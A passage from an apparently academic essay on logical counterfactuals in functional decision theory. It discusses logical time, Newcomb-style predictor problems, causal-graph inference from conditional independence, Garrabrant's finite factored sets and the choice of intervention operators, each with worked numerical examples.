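Demski also suggests that an agent can treat a game it plays only once as the latest round of a series. The earlier rounds are similar but simpler games, or the same game between the same players with less time to think. In a single prisoner's dilemma, Ada could work out what Cleo would do if she had only a moment to think, and cooperate only if that version of Cleo cooperates. Players who reason this way can sustain cooperation without sharing any code. But repeated games have many stable outcomes, including nearly constant defection, so the order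 of derivation does not ensure that the players will cooperate.

Demski calls logical time an informal aid to intuition and is not interested in a formal definition, except as part of a formal theory of logical causality. He does offer a simple model in which a machine prints every theorem of some system in order of proof length. A theorem's logical time is the moment the machine prints it.

In this model, logical time has two dimensions. A reasoner can be later than another by searching longer proofs or by using stronger axioms. Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" to PA gives a one-line proof of something PA cannot prove, and much shorter proofs of some of PA's own theorems. Suppose an agent can examine proofs of any length but has weak axioms, while its predictor has stronger axioms but examines only short proofs. Each is later than the other in one dimension, so each may be able to predict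 the other. The agent sees only that the predictor's calculation is short, so it concludes that the prediction comes earlier and is beyond its influence. But agents who act as if they controlled the prediction would do better.

Demski tries to combine the two dimensions with logical induction. A logical inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove, so running it for longer has much the same effect as strengthening its axioms. Its early predictions can be accurate but can also be wrong. Someone who predicts a later agent without running the agent's whole computation must accept some risk of error, and the agent's actual decision always adds a little information. Strictly speaking, the prediction therefore comes first and there is no loop.

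This produces a single order, but not the one that functional decision theory needs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor makes its prediction before Fiona chooses. If arrows always run from earlier to later, none can run from her decision to the prediction, so she should take both boxes.

### An agent with more computing power than its predictor

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a problem of this kind that Gary Drescher described. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, not on a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely.

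Suppose the predictor can carry out a thousand steps of calculation and the agent a million. The problem then unfolds as follows:

1. The predictor reasons that the agent will simulate her, learn her prediction and treat it as settled.
2. Such an agent takes both boxes, so she predicts "both boxes" and leaves box B empty.
3. The agent runs its simulation, which takes a thousand steps, and finds that she predicted "both boxes".
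4. It takes both boxes and receives $1,000.

An agent limited to a hundred steps could not simulate her. It might reason that she understands how it makes decisions, treat her prediction as depending on its choice, and take only box B. If she foresaw this, it would receive $1,000,000. The more capable agent receives $999,000 less because of its extra computing power.

The order of derivation causes the loss. The agent can calculate the prediction directly in a thousand steps, long before it makes its own decision. But the predictor reached her answer by reasoning about how the agent decides. If the agent had been disposed to take only box B whatever its simulation showed, she could have worked that out and filled the box.

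*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a similar loss in a bargaining game. Two players each name a whole number of dollars from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount she named, and otherwise both receive nothing. One player predicts the other perfectly, and the other knows this. The player who cannot predict names 9. The predictor foresees this and can do no better than name 1, so she gets $1 and the other player gets $9. If the predictor were sure to insist on 5, and the other player knew it, the other player would name 5 too.

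The agent might avoid this problem by deciding early. If it uses only a few hundred of its million steps and doesn't run the simulation, the predictor has time to follow its reasoning. The decision would then come before the prediction in logical time, so an arrow could run from the decision to the prediction. But the agent must recognise that it should stop before it knows what the simulation would show, and the order of proofs provides no general rule for this.

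Alternatively, the agent could intervene on something earlier than both its decision and the prediction. Demski takes this view of a hitchhiker stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if his face shows that he will pay later. The driver has learned from experience how people's faces relate to what they do, rather than simulating the hitchhiker, and Demski supposes that a much earlier logical fact governs this relation. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding fact would be how agents of this kind respond to predictors. Setting that fact would change both the decision and the prediction, and the arrows from it to each would run forward in logical time. The agent would still have to find out which earlier fact the predictor had used.

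### Whose order it is

Jack Gallagher's *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals* treats a proof of length k as an observation that a reasoner makes at time k, and lets influence pass only from earlier times to later ones. In the discussion that followed, Eisenstat asked whether 417 × 596 = 248532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156122. He found it absurd that there should be a fact about this, and even if there were one, we would have no way to discover it.

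Physicists face a similar question about which of two distant events comes first, and can answer that neither does because neither influences the other. That answer works for two unrelated multiplications, but it is less satisfactory for 6288 + 1048 = 7336 and 7336 − 1048 = 6288, which imply each other and have proofs of about the same length. If we supposed that the sum were 7337, we would need to know whether the subtraction would change too.

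Daniel Satanove pointed out in the same discussion that the method would probably work just as well if the proof of every statement of the form a + b = c were delayed by one step. The delay could put the subtraction before the addition. He concluded that the order should describe how a particular agent learns theorems, not a fundamental property of mathematics. An agent that searches in a more directed way, instead of going through proofs from shortest to longest, may find a long proof first.

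This makes the order easier to specify, since the designer of an artificial agent can record when it derives each fact. But two agents may then derive the same facts in different orders. In the long addition, someone who has peeked at the answer learns the digit first and can subtract to find the carry. If Ada and Cleo use different orders, they can disagree about whose choice is upstream. A commenter on *Logical Time* asked when agents would have any incentive to use compatible orders.

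Eisenstat raised a further difficulty about facts the agent already knows. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent may have to suppose the opposite of something it has already established. One could try to rewind the agent to a time before it knew the fact, but Eisenstat had found no principle for choosing which facts it should be ignorant of that also worked in other thought experiments. An agent that intervenes on a fact it knows to be true uses more than the probabilities it currently assigns, so its state of knowledge does not determine the intervention.

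An order also leaves out most of a causal graph, including which earlier statements are parents of a later one. For example, 2 + 2 = 4 has a shorter proof than Fermat's last theorem but isn't one of its parents in any useful sense. Eisenstat says a causal network of logical statements would need a table for each statement, giving its value for every combination of its parents' values. One can easily produce a network by putting the agent's decision first and drawing arrows from every statement to all the later ones. He says this works wherever reasoning from proofs already works, but it treats everything that provably follows from the decision as downstream of it. In his own counterexample, this would make the inconsistency of PA an effect of the agent's choice.

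## Finding dependencies from conditional independence

The order in which facts are derived does not show which earlier facts are the parents of a later one. For physical variables, statistics can supply some of this information without experiments, because different causal graphs make different variables independent. A limited reasoner also assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, so the same method might find the arrows between logical facts.

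### Inference on three variables

Suppose Ivy passes a bit to Jon, who passes it to Kay. Ivy's bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Jon and Kay each correctly copy the bit they receive with probability 0.9. Ivy's and Kay's bits agree with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so they are dependent. But once we know Jon's bit, learning Ivy's doesn't help us predict Kay's. If Jon has a 1, Kay has a 1 with probability 0.9, whatever Ivy had.

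Now suppose that the message went the other way, from Kay through Jon to Ivy. The probability that all three have a 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 in both cases, and every other combination also has the same probability in both. This is true of chains in general, because the laws of probability let us rewrite one as the other:

P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b) = P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b)

The probabilities are also the same if Jon wrote the message and sent it to both women. No record of past messages, however long, could distinguish these three graphs. But if someone changed Jon's bit, that would affect Kay's bit in the original chain, Ivy's in the reversed one, and both if Jon is the source.

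Two independent causes of one effect can become dependent once we learn that the effect occurred. Suppose a flight leaves late exactly when there is a storm or an engine fault, and the two are independent, each with probability 0.1. The flight is then late with probability 0.19. If we learn that it was late, the probability of a storm rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If we then learn that there was a fault, it falls back to 0.1, because the fault already accounts for the delay.

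| Graph | Are A and C independent? | Are they independent once we know B? |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | No | Yes |
| A ← B ← C | No | Yes |
| A ← B → C | No | Yes |
| A → B ← C | Yes | No |

Only the last graph has a unique pattern of independences, so it is the only one whose arrow directions we can infer from that pattern. This also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the independence of A and C is not a coincidence.

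One such pattern can determine the direction of other arrows. Suppose the pilot misses a meeting on some of the days when the flight is late. Storms and missed meetings are dependent, but become independent once we know whether the flight was late. If missed meetings caused delays, as storms do, then storms and missed meetings would be independent, and would become dependent once we knew whether the flight was late. So the arrow must run from the delay to the missed meeting.

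### Arrows in a reasoner's uncertainty

The long addition contains the same pattern. Before looking at the two digits in a column, a reasoner treats them as independent. If she then learns that the column produced a carry, the probability that the lower digit is a 9 rises from 0.1 to 0.19. If she also learns that the upper digit is a 0, the lower one must be a 9, since no smaller digit could have produced the carry. The digits are independent until she learns about the carry, so by the rule for physical variables, both are upstream of it. She reaches this natural answer without experimenting on a sum.

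Arrows found this way depend on what the reasoner has noticed. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture says that every elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. In the early 1980s, mathematicians knew of both claims but saw no connection between them. Gerhard Frey then suggested that a counterexample to Fermat's theorem would produce an elliptic curve that violated the conjecture, and Kenneth Ribet proved this in 1986. Andrew Wiles later proved enough of the conjecture to establish Fermat's theorem.

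Suppose that a mathematician in 1983 gave the conjecture a probability of 0.7 and Fermat's theorem a probability of 0.8, and treated them as independent. She would have given a probability of 0.14 to the conjecture being true and Fermat's theorem false. After Ribet's proof, this probability had to be 0, so her graph needed an arrow between the two statements.

Whether the arrow already existed in 1983 depends on what arrows represent. If they represent a reasoner's uncertainty, the arrow did not exist then. It may also disappear later, because once mathematicians have many separate proofs of both results, any remaining doubts about one will have little to do with doubts about the other. If arrows represent mathematics itself, the implication held all along, but so did the implications between every other pair of theorems. Treating arrows as uncertainty keeps the graph sparse. But under that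 reading, if Fiona has not noticed that the predictor's method must give the same answer as her own reasoning, her graph has no arrow to the prediction and she takes both boxes.

Ribet's proof did not give the new arrow a direction either. "The conjecture implies Fermat's theorem" is equivalent to "a counterexample to Fermat's theorem refutes the conjecture". If the mathematician kept her probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, she could describe them in two ways:

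- With the conjecture upstream, it has probability 0.7, and Fermat's theorem has probability 1 if it is true and 1/3 if it is false.
- With Fermat's theorem upstream, it has probability 0.8, and the conjecture has probability 0.875 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

A third statement, such as another conjecture that also implies Fermat's theorem, could settle the direction of the dependence. If she considers the two conjectures independent, both are upstream of the theorem. If she thinks they are dependent but become independent once she knows whether the theorem is true, at least one of them is downstream of it. Both judgements are compatible with the two implications, so her probabilities determine the direction.

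The method is more informative about proofs and what they prove. Suppose two mathematicians announce proofs of an open conjecture by unrelated methods. The conjecture has a probability of 0.5, and if it is true, each proof is correct with probability 0.6. If it is false, both proofs must be wrong. Finding that one proof is correct raises the probability that the other is correct from 0.3 to 0.6. But for someone who already knows that the conjecture is true, checking one proof gives no information about the other. If the proofs were two causes of the conjecture's truth, they would instead be independent at first and dependent once the conjecture was known to be true. At least one arrow must therefore run from the conjecture to a proof. Shared lemmas would complicate this, but one could give them their own nodes.

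One might object that none of these diagrams is causal, because theorems are not events in space and time, and an unproved truth does not make anything happen. The objection matters little for prediction, where the structure alone is useful, as it was for the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune, but it matters more when using the diagrams to decide what an intervention would do.

### Three ways to obtain the independences

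A 2026 blog post, *Operationalizing FDT*, proposes building graphs for functional decision theory from conditional independence. It treats the independence rules as the only part of causality that matters for this purpose. The post acknowledges that graphs with the same independences can respond differently to interventions. However, it expects real graphs to include many variables, so if X does not cause Y, some other variable will probably reveal this, as the missed meeting did for the delayed flight.

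The simplest source of independences is the agent's own probabilities. An agent that can't work everything out already needs a joint probability distribution over logical facts, and we can check that distribution for the patterns in the table. This works only while the agent is uncertain. Once Fiona foresees that she will take only box B, her choice has a probability close to 1 and is nearly independent of everything else. An ideal reasoner has this problem with every mathematical fact, because it is certain of them all.

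The post therefore suggests rewinding the agent to a time before it knew the answers. If the agent is a logical inductor, one could use its prices from an earlier step. Otherwise, one might restore an old state of the agent or erase some of its arguments. The author has no specific proposal for doing this and notes that the agent must forget a fact's value but remember how the fact relates to others.

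The history of Fermat's theorem shows why this is difficult. If we rewind a mathematician to 1990, she is unsure of both claims but knows that they are connected. In 1983 she is still unsure of both but doesn't know that they are connected, so the arrow between them disappears. To choose between the two dates, we would need to know already whether the arrow belongs in the graph.

The post's other suggestion avoids rewinding by measuring how much structure two facts share. It adapts algorithmic mutual information, which is defined for strings of symbols:

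I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

K(X) is the length of the shortest program that prints X, and K(X, Y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both X and Y. For two unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 1,000 + 1,000 − 2,000 = 0. If Y is X written backwards, one program can print both with only a few extra instructions, so the result is about 1,000.

For logical facts, we replace programs with proofs. Two facts are dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined. Suppose it takes 1,000 lines to work out a product and 20 more to show that a calculator displays it. Proving what the calculators in Paris and Tokyo display then takes 1,020 lines each separately, but only 1,040 lines together, so the proofs share 1,000 lines. If we take the product as a premise, the proofs take 20 lines each and 40 together,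 so they share none. The displays are therefore dependent, but become independent given the product, as the graph with arrows from the product to each display requires. A chain from one display through the product to the other would fit equally well.

People often become confident of a mathematical statement without a proof, so the author would extend the measure to heuristic arguments. For example, one can estimate how many primes lie in a range by treating them as if they were scattered at random.

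This approach has the advantage of working for facts the agent already knows. However, a commenter objected that it can detect only positive dependence. Two facts can also make each other less likely, so that P(A and B) is less than P(A) × P(B), as with the storm and the engine fault once we know that the flight was late. But writing one proof after the other proves both facts, so the shortest combined proof is at most a few symbols longer than the two separate proofs together. As the discussion noted, having a proof of A cannot make B harder to prove. A graph does not need to record whether a dependence is positive or negative, but this measure would treat two facts that only make each other less likely as independent, so the graph could lack an arrow that it needs.

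All three methods only check a graph already drawn. The post's procedure starts with "an intuitive guess" at the causal structure and revises it until its independences match. The author says that a proper formalisation would eliminate the guess. Until then, we must use intuition to choose between graphs that pass the same checks, such as one where the prediction depends on Fiona's decision and one where it depends directly on the product of 678 and 987.

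### Where determinism defeats graphs

Mathematics poses a further problem for Pearl's method, because mathematical facts often determine one another. The same problem arises with the perfect barometer, whose needle always matches the pressure. Both are informative about the storm, but once we know one, learning the other gives us no further information. No graph has exactly these independences. If an arrow connects the pressure to the storm, the graph implies that the pressure should still be informative after we have read the needle.

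In *Factored Space Models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) show that this happens more generally when some variables are functions of others. In their example, the graph includes several quantities, their average, and a variable that depends on the average. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) recalls that soon after the discovery of logical induction, he and others considered using its probabilities to infer logical causality by Pearl's method. He now thinks this approach was "doomed to fail" because so many of the variables determine one another.

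His alternative does not use graphs. Suppose a reasoner picks two nine-digit odd numbers at random and has not tested whether they are prime. About one in ten such numbers is prime, so she gives these probabilities to the four possibilities:

- Both are prime: 0.01.
- Only the first is prime: 0.09.
- Only the second is prime: 0.09.
- Neither is prime: 0.81.

Let A be the question of whether the first number is prime, and B the question of whether the second is. Let D be the question of whether the answers to A and B differ (their exclusive-or). An ordinary graph with arrows from A and B to D has the right independences for these three questions. But suppose we add a fourth question: which of the four possible pairs of answers to A and B is the actual one? Its answer determines the answers to A and B, and vice versa. Once we know either the fourth answer or the answers to A and B, learning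 the other gives us no more information about D. So no graph has the right independences for all four questions, just as with the barometer.

One could leave the fourth question out, but the method would then depend on someone choosing the right variables. In his slides, Garrabrant, in *Finite Factored Sets*, calls this "cheating", because the choice of variables does much of the work. He instead considers every question that one can ask about a set of possibilities, using four definitions:

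- A factorisation is a set of questions, called factors, such that each combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. Every factor must have at least two possible answers.
- The history of a question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it.
- Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- One question is before another if its history is contained in the other's. It is strictly before if the other's history also contains something more.

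The four possibilities have four factorisations:

| Factors | History of A | History of B | History of D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A and B | A and B are strictly before D |
| A and D | A | A and D | D | A and D are strictly before B |
| B and D | B and D | B | D | B and D are strictly before A |
| One four-way question | The four-way question | The four-way question | The four-way question | None is strictly before another |

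The number of factorisations grows quickly with the number of possibilities, and a set of eight has 1,681. Garrabrant chooses among them by looking at which questions are independent. He proves that two questions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. He also extends the definitions and the theorem to independence given a third question. A reasoner who finds that two questions are independent can therefore tentatively treat them as orthogonal and work out what follows.

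In the example, A and B are independent. D is not independent of A, since the answers differ with probability 0.9 if the first number is prime and 0.1 if it is not. The order follows in four steps:

1. Since A and B are orthogonal, their histories have no factor in common.
2. The answers to B and D settle A, so every factor in A's history is in the history of B or of D. None is in B's, so all of them are in D's.
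3. By the same argument, D's history contains all of B's.
4. B's history is not empty, because its answer can vary. D's history therefore contains something that A's does not, so A is strictly before D.

By symmetry, B is also strictly before D. This result holds for every factored set that makes A and B orthogonal, even if it includes hidden factors. Pearl's method, given only A and D, would show that they are dependent but not which came first. Garrabrant's method also tests whether A is independent of B, the exclusive-or of A and D. It is, so A comes before D. This matches the intuition that whether two numbers differ in primality depends on whether each is prime.

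Garrabrant and colleagues extend the theorem from independence in every such distribution to independence throughout any small region of them. They also show that in a factored space built from an ordinary causal graph, one of the graph's variables is strictly before another exactly when the first is upstream of the second, so the new order agrees with the causal graph's order wherever both apply.

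### When every probability is one half

The argument depends on the primes being uncommon. Suppose instead that A is whether one digit in a long calculation is odd, and B is whether another digit is odd. A reasoner who has not done the calculation gives each a probability of one half, and D also has probability one half. Learning the answer to A now leaves her probability for D unchanged, so the three questions are pairwise independent, although the answers to any two determine the third. The independence of A and B implies that B is strictly before D, but the independence of A and D implies the reverse, so no factored set satisfies both.

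With physical coins, this coincidence is fragile. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. If the other coin is fair, its result is no longer independent of the exclusive-or. A digit can't be biased the way a coin can. The reasoner assigns probability one half because it has no reason to favour odd over even, and more data about coins would not change that. Garrabrant expects such distributions to appear often, at least approximately, in logical induction. He calls this a major obstacle and says that his framework is closer than Pearl's to inferring logical causality but "still far from ready". In the interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he told Filan that he hopes to handle these cases by adding symmetries to a factored set, but he had only part of an idea.

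The long addition has the same problem. To get the twentieth digit of the sum, one adds the two digits above it and the carry, and keeps the last digit of the result. If the reasoner has not looked at the upper of these two digits, it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and so is the digit of the sum. One can compute either from the other by adding or subtracting, and their probabilities have the same form. From independence, one can therefore infer that the digits of one column are upstream of the carry, but not that the carry is upstream of the next digit of the sum.

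If she has seen the 3 and the 4 in the twentieth column, the digit is 7 without a carry and 8 with one. "Was there a carry?" and "Is the digit a 7 or an 8?" then divide the possibilities in the same way, so in Garrabrant's framework they are the same question and neither is strictly before the other. He told Filan that he sees nothing real about variables beyond the information they contain. On this view, the question of whether the carry or the digit is upstream has no answer.

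This approach suits Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Garrabrant treats what the agent does as one variable that affects both the contents of the box and the agent's choice, like the single node in Fiona's graph. The approach also excludes the predictor who guesses "both boxes" for everyone, because as long as Fiona is unsure what she will do, her choice can vary and the guess can't, so the two are different variables.

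### An order without a general intervention

Garrabrant wants a new order mainly because agents seem to create causal loops. A chess player predicts her opponent's reply, chooses a move based on that prediction, and thereby affects the actual reply. If the predicted and actual replies are one variable, that variable comes both before and after her move. Garrabrant proposes to treat the prediction as a coarser, less detailed version of the actual reply. In a factored set, a coarser version of a variable is never later than the variable itself, because whatever determines the variable also determines the coarser version. The coarse prediction can then come first, followed by the move and then the fully detailed reply.

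The same rule has strange results for someone who wants to intervene. Suppose a program computes a large sum and then reports whether it is even. The report contains less information than the sum, so the rule counts it as no later than the sum, although the program produced it afterwards. If an agent could change only what came later than the sum, she could set the sum to an odd number and still have to suppose that it was even. "Before" in this sense depends on how much information a question contains, so it does not always match the order in which a program computes one result from another.

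Garrabrant also describes a form of surgery that replaces the answers to some of the factors in the actual possibility and keeps the rest. If A and B are the factors and neither number is prime, changing the answer to A gives the possibility in which only the first number is prime. B stays the same and D changes, as one would want.

Surgery on D does not have a definite result. If neither number is prime and we suppose that the answers differ, either number could be the prime one. Garrabrant calls a question "counterfactable" if its answer settles every factor in its history, and D's answer does not. He also gives a weaker condition that takes into account what the agent cares about. Which number we change matters if a prize depends on the first number, but not if it depends only on whether the answers differ.

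An agent's decision is usually more like D than like A, since the agent reaches it by working out other things. Suppose Fiona's function returns "take only box B" if exactly one of the two numbers is prime, and "take both boxes" otherwise. If the contents of box B depend on the numbers only through her decision, the weaker condition holds and she can safely suppose a different output. If the predictor relies on a shortcut that tests only the first number, the condition fails. Garrabrant's definition correctly classifies this as a problem case but does not specify what she should suppose.

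It also differs from the intervention in equation 4, which would change the output and leave both numbers as they are. None of the four possibilities fits that description. To add possibilities that do, Fiona would need a separate factor for how her function responds to the numbers. She could include this factor while she was unsure of the response, but once she knew it, the factor would have only one possible answer, which the definition of a factorisation rules out.

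## Carrying out the intervention once a graph is given

Even if Fiona has a complete graph and no doubts about its arrows, Pearl's rule does not tell her exactly what to do. The rule was made for physical acts, and everything downstream of a physical act lies in the future. Someone deciding whether to strike a match can't already have seen whether it lit. But a decision function's output does not occur at a particular time, and a predictor may have acted on it long ago, so an agent can already have observed something downstream of the output she is about to set.

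### A hitchhiker who is already in town

The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver who predicts people very well will take the agent to town if and only if the driver expects to be paid once they arrive, although nobody can then force the agent to pay. The agent is now in town and must decide whether to pay. *Operationalizing FDT* assigns the rescue a value of 1,000 and the payment a cost of 1, so an agent who is rescued and pays gets 999, and one left in the desert gets 0.

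In the agent's graph, arrows run from her function's output to the payment and to the driver's prediction, and from the prediction to "I am in town". To imagine refusing, she cuts any arrows into the output and sets it to "refuse". If she keeps her observation that she is in town, she is still there and has saved 1, so refusing is worth 1,000. If she first discards all her observations downstream of the output, the driver foresees the refusal and leaves her behind, so refusing is worth 0.

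One can also ask whether to cut the incoming arrows at all, which makes four possible operators:

| Operator | Cuts the arrows into the decision? | Forgets downstream observations? | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Does she pay the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut only | Yes | No | 999 | 1,000 | No |
| Cut and forget | Yes | Yes | 999 | 0 | Yes |
| Condition only | No | No | 999 | 1,000 | No |
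| Forget only | No | Yes | 999 | 0 | Yes |

"Condition only" is evidential decision theory applied to the function's output. The values of 1,000 assume that the driver has a tiny chance of error. If the driver were infallible, an agent who refuses could not be in town, so an agent who kept the observation of being in town would evaluate refusing by conditioning on an event with probability zero.

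Under the forgetting operators, paying is better as long as the driver predicts correctly at least slightly more than half the time. If she is right 99% of the time, for example, paying is worth 0.99 × 999, or about 989, and refusing is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. An agent who uses either of the other two operators pays only if she has committed herself in advance, or has a general policy of acting as she would have committed herself to act. Otherwise, she will seldom reach town.

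The agent could also take a middle course between keeping the observation and erasing it. As in Tavares and colleagues' language, she could use the observation to infer which chance events occurred and hold only those fixed. Here the chance event is a mistake by the driver, which has probability 0.01. Her decision would then depend on how likely she had thought she was to pay. If she had given herself a 50% chance of paying, being in town makes it 99% likely that the driver judged her correctly, so she should pay. If she had given herself less than about a 1% chance, the driver probably made a mistake. The same mistake would have left her in the desert if her function had returned "pay", so she should refuse.

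### A proof about dying and burning money

An agent using either forgetting operator pays the driver, but *Operationalizing FDT* distinguishes the operators with a case called logical XOR blackmail (XOR is the exclusive "or"). Early in life, an agent finds a proof that either she will die soon or she will burn $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money is not upstream of dying, and she must decide whether to burn it.

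Suppose that some earlier logical fact settles both matters. With probability one half it leads her to burn the money and live, and otherwise to keep the money and die. Suppose also that she values her survival at $1,000,000. The operators then give different advice:

- With "forget only", the arrow from the earlier fact to her decision stays in place. Burning the money tells her that she will live, so it costs her $10, while keeping it tells her that she will die, a loss of $1,000,000. She burns it.
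- With "cut and forget", her decision says nothing about the earlier fact. She has an even chance of dying either way, so burning the money loses $500,010 on average and keeping it loses $500,000. She keeps it.

To reach the second answer, she has to imagine burning the money and dying anyway, which contradicts what she has proved. A defender of interventions should accept this contradiction, since intervening on a logical fact always sets aside some theorem.

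The contrast depends on where the graph puts the proved statement. She could instead treat "exactly one of these will happen" as a separate node, with arrows from burning and dying. The statement is then downstream of her decision, so both forgetting operators erase it, and she doesn't burn the money under either one. "Cut only" keeps the statement, and under it she does burn the money. We can't rank the four operators by their results on this puzzle without first specifying the graph.

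The puzzle's author also doubts that anyone could be in this position. The puzzle comes from an ordinary blackmail case in which an honest predictor sends a letter only if the recipient's house has no termites and the recipient will pay her, or it has termites and the recipient will not pay. The recipient learns from the letter that either the house has termites or he will pay, but not both. Without such a message, it is hard to see how an agent could prove that burning money and dying exclude each other unless one depended on the other. Still, one might think that a verdict about the right choice should hold even if the case turns out to be impossible, especially in a theory that relies on impossible suppositions.

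The author does not choose between the two operators. "Forget only" is more likely to support cooperation with distant strangers who reason similarly, because the agent can treat her own choice as evidence about theirs. But it would stop Cheryl from eating her harmless banana if her deficiency is upstream of her decision, which is a strong reason to cut.

### Changing the node instead of the probabilities

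Yudkowsky and Soares don't need Fiona to forget her observation, because she never updates her probabilities, P, on it. In equation 4, the observation is part of the function's input, so when she sees something different, she sets a different variable and leaves P unchanged.

They work this out for the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which they regard as equivalent to the hitchhiker's problem. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that Fiona would take only that box on seeing it full. Fiona's graph has one node for what her function returns when she sees a full box and another for what it returns when she sees an empty one. The prediction depends on the first node and determines which of the two controls her act. Let *q* be the probability that she takes both boxes when box B is empty. She sees that it is full and compares two settings of the "full"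 node:

- If it returns "take only box B", her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*.
- If it returns "take both boxes", her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*.

The first is larger whatever *q* is, so she takes only one box and leaves behind $1,000 that she can see. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that she would probably have seen an empty box. The formula printed for this case also lists the observation that the box is full, but the calculation does not hold that observation fixed. If it did, taking both boxes would be worth $1,001,000 and taking one $1,000,000.

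Although this may look like ignoring evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Fiona does respond to what she sees, by changing where she intervenes. For everyday evidence, the result is the same as updating. Suppose she sees dark clouds on one day in five and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her response to dark clouds affects her only on cloudy days. On the other days a different node controls what she does, so those days add the same expected utility to both options and cannot change which is better.

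Changing nodes and forgetting can still lead to different choices. Suppose a predictor looks up a distant digit of π. If it is even, she asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on being told it was even. The agent is told that it is even. The digit is not downstream of the agent's decision, so neither forgetting operator erases it, and paying would lose the agent $100. If the agent instead changes the node, leaving the probabilities at one half and setting the response to being told "even", paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so the agent pays.

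But if she calculates the digit herself, the result seems to belong among her beliefs, P, rather than her observations, x. The digit is then certain to be even, so the $10,000 no longer affects her decision, and she refuses. Her choice would depend on whether she used a calculator or did the calculation herself. *Operationalizing FDT*, whose procedure has to draw the same boundary between P and x, calls it arbitrary and ugly.

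That procedure also never updates on observations, for a reason unrelated to the hitchhiker. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell the awakenings apart. At each one, they offer her a bet that loses $3 on heads and wins $1 on tails. If she always accepts, she loses $0.50 on average, since 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50. But if she raises the probability of tails to 2/3 because tails produces more awakenings, and also credits her decision with the winnings from both, she counts the second awakening twice and expects to gain 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, or about $0.33. Functional decision theory seems to face this problem because it also counts the results of many copies' actions as results of one decision.

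If the hitchhiker follows a rule against updating, she never updates her probabilities on "I am in town", so she has nothing to erase. Forgetting matters only for downstream facts she has worked out by reasoning, which are the hardest to forget.

### Forgetting a value but not a connection

Suppose the hitchhiker has simulated the driver and found that the driver predicts "pay". She has to forget this result but remember that the prediction depends on her own function. This is easy in a finished causal model, which stores the equation for the prediction separately from its current value. An agent whose beliefs come from arguments and memories may not separate the two. If she erases only the result, she can recover it by running the simulation again, but if she also erases the driver's program, she loses her reason for drawing the arrow from her function to the prediction.

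Ordinary memories cause the same problem. The driver may have explained during the ride how she reads people's faces. They talked only because the driver had decided to rescue the agent, so the conversation is downstream of the agent's function. An agent who forgets everything downstream forgets the conversation and loses her evidence that the driver can predict her. The arrow then disappears from the agent's graph, and she doesn't pay the driver.

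Changing nodes handles this case better, but only if, before the conversation, P assigned some probability to meeting a driver with this skill and G contained the right arrow for that possibility. Measuring how much structure two proofs share does not help either. It might show that the prediction and the decision are connected even though the agent knows both, but she would still need a probability for each prediction once she had set the decision.

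### Links that carry information both ways

Another approach changes the graph and leaves the operator nearly unchanged. In *Concrete Causation*, Poellinger (2012) adds undirected links to an ordinary causal model and calls the result a causal knowledge pattern. Each link joins two variables whose values correspond one to one, such as a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit, neither of which causes the other. Surgery removes arrows but leaves these links intact.

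Poellinger needs three rules to keep such a graph consistent:

- Setting one variable also sets every variable linked to it, and cuts all the arrows into any of them. Otherwise a heater with an arrow to the Fahrenheit reading could contradict someone who had set the Celsius one.
- Nobody may set linked variables to values that conflict, such as 20 degrees Celsius and 32 degrees Fahrenheit.
- If one merges all linked variables into a single node, the remaining arrows must not form a loop.

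In Poellinger's graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's deliberation to her act, and another from the prediction to the contents of box B. A two-way link joins the act and the prediction. When the agent sets her act to "take only box B", she cuts the arrow from her deliberation, but the link changes the prediction to match her act. Box B is therefore full, and she does best by taking only that box. Poellinger denies that either the act or the prediction causes the other. He treats the prediction as an image of the act, so information about the act can reach an earlier time without a causal arrow pointing backwards.

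Poellinger prefers this to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's proposal, in which the act and the prediction have a common cause, the situation in which the agent decides. He objects that choosing would then amount to discovering an inclination that was already fixed. Fiona's graph also has a common parent for the act and the prediction, but she sets that parent instead of discovering its value. Merging Poellinger's linked pair produces a graph much like hers. His version is attractive because the agent supposes only that she acts differently, which is not mathematically impossible.

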